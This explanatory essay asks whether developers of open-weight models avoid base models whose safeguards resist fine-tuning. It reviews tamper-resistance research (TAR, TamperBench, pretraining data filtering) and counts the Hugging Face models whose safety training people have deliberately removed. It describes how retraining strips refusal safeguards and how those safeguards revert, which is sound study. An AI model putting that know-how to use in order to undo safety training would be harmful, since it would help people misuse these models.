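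Two companies changed what they released. Black Forest Labs offered no undistilled open version of FLUX.1 but published two for klein, and Krea presented Raw as an answer to a shortage it had noticed itself. Responses like these would let developers' preferences influence later base models, but two companies are too few to establish a trend.

Some makers are instead trying to make light training unnecessary. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a copy of the official page for a guidance-distilled 32-billion-parameter model, advertises "No need for finetuning" because users can supply reference pictures of a character or style. Pony Diffusion's maker, who dislikes adapters, plans to build version 8 around the same idea. If reference pictures replace most style adapters, the people who still train image models will mostly be those who need deep changes, and distillation will reduce the number of a base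 model's derivatives by a larger share than it did in 2024.

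## Does the market penalise models that resist change?

Distilling an image model to make it faster also makes it hard to fine-tune, as a side effect. The maker of a language model might make it hard to fine-tune on purpose, by building in values or safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and might then lose downstream developers to a rival.

Resistance to change gives developers a reason to switch models in two situations. The resistance might spread beyond its target, so that a model built never to help with weapons is also slow to learn chess commentary. Or it might affect only its target but block a change that many developers want.

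How much this matters depends on how many developers leave. Suppose half of all base models have a durable safeguard, and each has 97 derivatives for every 100 of a similar model without one. If makers copied training recipes in proportion to derivatives, models with the safeguard would fall from 50% to 42% of base models after ten generations. That would take about seven years, since Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 came out seven to ten months apart. If the safeguard instead halved the number of derivatives, the share would fall to 11% after only three generations. These figures are invented, and makers do not copy recipes so mechanically, but losing 3% of derivatives would clearly matter much less than losing 50%.

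### Why ordinary safeguards resist so little

Most makers add safeguards in post-training, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* offers a theory of why these are easy to lose. It treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, and compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. When further training pulls on the chain, the model's fit to each dataset changes roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a model saw 10,000 times as much data in pretraining as in post-training, later training would disturb its post-trained behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as its pretrained behaviour.

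In one experiment with film reviews, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B to write in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out more positive, but lost that tone faster and ended up less positive than the others. Their higher starting point could explain the faster drop but not the lower end point. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

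The researchers also saved copies of three models at successive points in instruction training. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers produced a lower error than the reverse, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and the theory depends on an untested assumption about how training data are distributed.

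*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and argues that the training examples that cause the most reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the model would have predicted. A hobbyist who teaches a model an unusual style of chess commentary might therefore weaken a safeguard on an unrelated subject.

Safeguards that are this easy to remove are unlikely to hinder developers' training enough to drive them away. A maker who wants safeguards to withstand fine-tuning has to take additional measures.

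### Early tamper-resistant models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method that trains a safeguard against simulated attempts to remove it. TAR starts from a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that already does badly on a hazardous subject. Each round simulates short training runs that would restore the knowledge, then adjusts the original weights so that such runs fail. A second part of the objective is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

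The table shows percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. General accuracy covers subjects unrelated to the restricted one.

| Restricted subject | General accuracy, ordinary model | General accuracy, TAR | Hazardous subject, ordinary model | Hazardous subject, TAR after retraining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
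| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

The safeguard held up well against most retraining attempts, but general accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average. Weakening the safeguard preserved more general accuracy but gave less protection against retraining. In biology, a weaker setting kept general accuracy at 62.5%, but the hazardous score reached 39.9% after retraining.

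These losses appear before anyone fine-tunes the model. A developer comparing it with the ordinary Llama in a public ranking would probably reject it for its lower scores and never find out whether it was hard to fine-tune.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, using texts about economics. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the model with restricted biology knowledge and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the one with restricted chemistry knowledge, while scores on hazardous questions barely changed. The protected models could still learn an unrelated subject, but the researchers did not train an unprotected Llama on the same texts, so it is unclear whether the safeguard slowed the learning. They also did not test whether the models forgot other subjects.

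Later tests were less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. It tried nine ways of weakening each model's safeguards, searched for the most damaging settings, and counted only results that kept at least 90% of the model's general score. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests.

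TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the ordinary Llama. But before any tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, while the ordinary model scored about 0.45. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of the difference, and incorrect answers accounted for the rest.

Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09 on MMLU-Pro, which is no better than guessing, and still did not prevent harmful answers after retraining. Most of the others made little difference to harmfulness. Carefully tuning the defences did help against a much weaker form of retraining, where a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. The tuned defences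 still failed against full-strength retraining.

Developers would have good reason to avoid several of these models, but mainly because of their lower quality rather than their resistance to change. Nobody can yet observe how the market would treat a lasting refusal safeguard that left the rest of the model unaffected.

Some developers might prefer a defended model because even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, as it did in these tests. A bank that trains a model on its customer-service records would have to repair any safeguards the training weakened. After harmless training, one of the defended Llamas had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version, and matched it on MMLU-Pro. The bank might still choose the defended model even though it offered almost no protection against deliberate retraining.

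### Removing knowledge before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of the damage by removing documents about hazardous biology before training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The simplest version of their filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put many of them back.

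The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and still lacked the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. This suggests that cleaning the pretraining data can be fairly inexpensive, although *Language Models Resist Alignment* describes it as effective but not cost-effective. The main inconvenience is that a maker has to decide what to remove before pretraining starts.

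This is the best evidence that resistance can be narrow. O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew and whether the missing knowledge returned, but they did not measure how well the models learned new tasks or how much they forgot in the process. A large difference between the filtered and unfiltered models would be surprising, since filtering kept more than nine-tenths of the documents. Anyone with modest computing power could check, because the researchers published matching versions of both.

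Filtering probably hurts mainly developers who work on topics close to the filtered subject. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, but the filtered models could still use biological information in a prompt, so a microbiology tutor built on one could work from textbook passages. This also leaves a gap in the safeguard, because a user could put the filtered information in a prompt.

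Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for values. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that specialised facts come from a small set of documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests require no precise knowledge. A maker is unlikely to produce a durably honest model by deleting every document that mentions a lie. Some leanings from pretraining do persist, as in the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it is unclear how a maker would choose them in advance.

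### How many developers want fewer restrictions?

Even a perfectly narrow safeguard could leave a maker with fewer derivatives if enough people want the behaviour it blocks. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. With merges and datasets, the total was 12,360 repositories.

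These numbers are small compared with the total number of derivatives. About 38% of the repositories came from Chinese base models, and Qwen made up 80% of those, or roughly 3,800. Llama accounted for about 3,700. The table compares these estimates with Hugging Face's totals for the two families, from March 2026 for Qwen and August 2026 for Llama. The last column assumes that copies are equally common in both families.

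| Family | Repositories with safeguards removed | All derivatives | Share | Share counting only original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3,800 | 113,000 | 3% | 1% |
| Llama | 3,700 | 32,000 | 11% | 3% |

The shares are rough estimates. Many compressed copies probably list the modified model as their parent instead of Qwen or Llama, so the totals may leave them out, which would make the shares too high. A search based mainly on keywords also misses models with unremarkable names, which would make the shares too low.

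Llama's higher share might mean that developers find its safeguards more annoying. But Qwen also has many derivatives for purposes such as mathematics, where refusals hardly matter.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 less restricted models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few popular models raise that figure considerably. The ten most downloaded had over 2.5 million each. So far more people must use these models than make them, even if programs account for many of the downloads.

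Production has grown quickly since then, but demand may not have kept pace. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original models a month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after new software made the work much easier. Applications built on such models had already grown from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025, which 10a Labs links to easier installation. The later surge in models therefore seems to have come more from easier production than from a sudden increase in the number of people who wanted one.

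Some of this demand comes from people with harmful aims. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and others were for cybersecurity, processing documents or writing fiction. There is also commercial demand. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned a less restricted version of a Mistral model and sells access to such models.

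At present, these developers add to the derivative counts of safety-trained models. 10a Labs concludes that they choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. They have no reason to choose another model if a safeguard is easy to remove, so the maker could lose their derivatives only if the safeguard works.

If a maker blocked everything these developers want, it might directly lose between 1% and 11% of its derivatives, judging by the table. The indirect loss could be larger, because other people build on the modified models. For example, others made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 originals.

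A narrower safeguard should deter far fewer users. Someone writing a horror story may want a model that never refuses to write a violent scene, but is unlikely to miss expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested would not affect most of this demand.

### What gpt-oss can tell us

A prominent release is gpt-oss from OpenAI, which is known for its safety training. It came out in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. If developers avoided safety-trained models on principle, it should have done badly.

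By most measures, gpt-oss did well. Lambert and Brand found that after a strong first week, it went on to accumulate more downloads than Mistral's long-established models. Interconnects cites its strength as a sign that Qwen's rivals still have opportunities. An early tally on Hugging Face also showed wider adoption of gpt-oss than of DeepSeek's R1, which had 550 derivatives within a week of its launch.

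The later derivative counts are less impressive. In the mid-2026 snapshot, OpenAI had 16,596 derivatives, more than Mistral, but that total covers 30 base models, and OpenAI also publishes Whisper, a speech-recognition model, through the same account. About three-quarters of the derivatives were full fine-tunes, probably mostly of small models like Whisper. Even if all 3,592 of OpenAI's adapters came from gpt-oss, they would equal only about 4% of Qwen's total. Lambert and Brand also found that OpenAI and every other maker except Qwen were substantially behind Meta and Google in new derivatives.

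gpt-oss has few derivatives relative to its downloads, which is consistent with the market penalising models that resist change, but there are also simpler explanations. Even the smaller version is too large for many hobbyists to train comfortably, whereas Qwen offers models with under a billion parameters. Many people who download a finished reasoning model also don't plan to change it.

The success of gpt-oss shows that a safety-trained model can attract many users. It does not show how developers would respond to safeguards they could not remove. 10a Labs notes that nearly all the major open-weight families come with safety post-training, so developers who left gpt-oss for Qwen or Llama would not have avoided it.

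### What makers publish and what they advertise

Many makers publish their raw pretrained models, called base models, which lets developers avoid the maker's post-training. The base models that Li and colleagues tested came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Hossain and colleagues used base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss only in post-trained form.

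Withholding the raw model probably does little to make safeguards last. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen3-4B resisted deliberate retraining somewhat better than the raw version, with an average harmfulness of 0.76 afterwards, compared with 0.84. The post-trained Llama 3 models resisted less well than the raw ones, apparently because they gave better answers of every kind, including harmful ones. Withholding the raw model hinders developers who want a neutral starting point more than people who want to remove a safeguard.

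Microsoft's *gpt oss 20B*, a catalogue page for the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, lists "Fine-tunable" as a feature and promises full customisation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* describes the series as suitable for "versatile developer use cases". Tongyi-MAI made a similar promise about Z-Image. Makers evidently think that ease of fine-tuning appeals to some developers, but a line in a feature list is easy to add and does not show that anyone trained the model differently.

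Alibaba's staff have gone further and helped develop Li and colleagues' test, which measures something close to fine-tunability. Makers could use the test on their own unfinished models as easily as downstream developers could use it on published ones. It also counts appropriate refusals and warnings as part of a good answer, so makers who followed it would not be selecting against safety in general. However, it does not measure whether safe behaviour survives further training.

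No maker of a major open-weight language model seems to advertise resistance to modification. Given the results of Hossain and colleagues, it would be hard to defend a claim that a model's refusals resist modification. Filtering pretraining data would support a narrower claim, and O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have mentioned removing harmful material from theirs. But none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, a developer choosing a model can't seek out or avoid a filtered one, except by noticing gaps in its knowledge.

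OpenAI also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for safety reasoning. A company can run a model like this alongside its own fine-tuned assistant, so the protection does not depend on how fine-tuning changes the assistant. This avoids any conflict between protection and ease of fine-tuning, but only for developers who want the protection, since others can leave out the second model.

### Reasons beyond derivative counts

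Makers may add durable safeguards even if they lose some developers as a result, because the safeguards could reduce their legal liability. American tort law requires a company to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a maker could fall short of that standard if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause a disaster. A company with large assets might accept losing 3% of its derivatives to reduce that legal risk. The argument is weaker for a small laboratory with little to lose in court, and courts might also decide that ordinary safeguards are enough.

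Safety policies can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues cite warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their closed models may be able to give serious help with weapons, either already or soon. A maker whose rules forbid releasing such knowledge could filter it out of an open-weight model, whatever developers preferred.

Income from hosting models also matters, although its influence is harder to document. A company that charges customers to use models on its own computers earns nothing directly when someone else publishes an adapter. It may release open weights to build a reputation, and then care more about downloads and good reviews than about derivatives. It might prefer that its largest customers not fine-tune their own copies.

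A company that hosts its model can also protect safeguards without making the weights resistant to change. Hossain and colleagues point out that a provider offering fine-tuning as a service can check the training data, adjust the training or repair the model afterwards. The maker of an open-weight model has none of these options once people have downloaded it. A maker who worries about misuse may therefore keep a model closed, so that it has no public derivatives.
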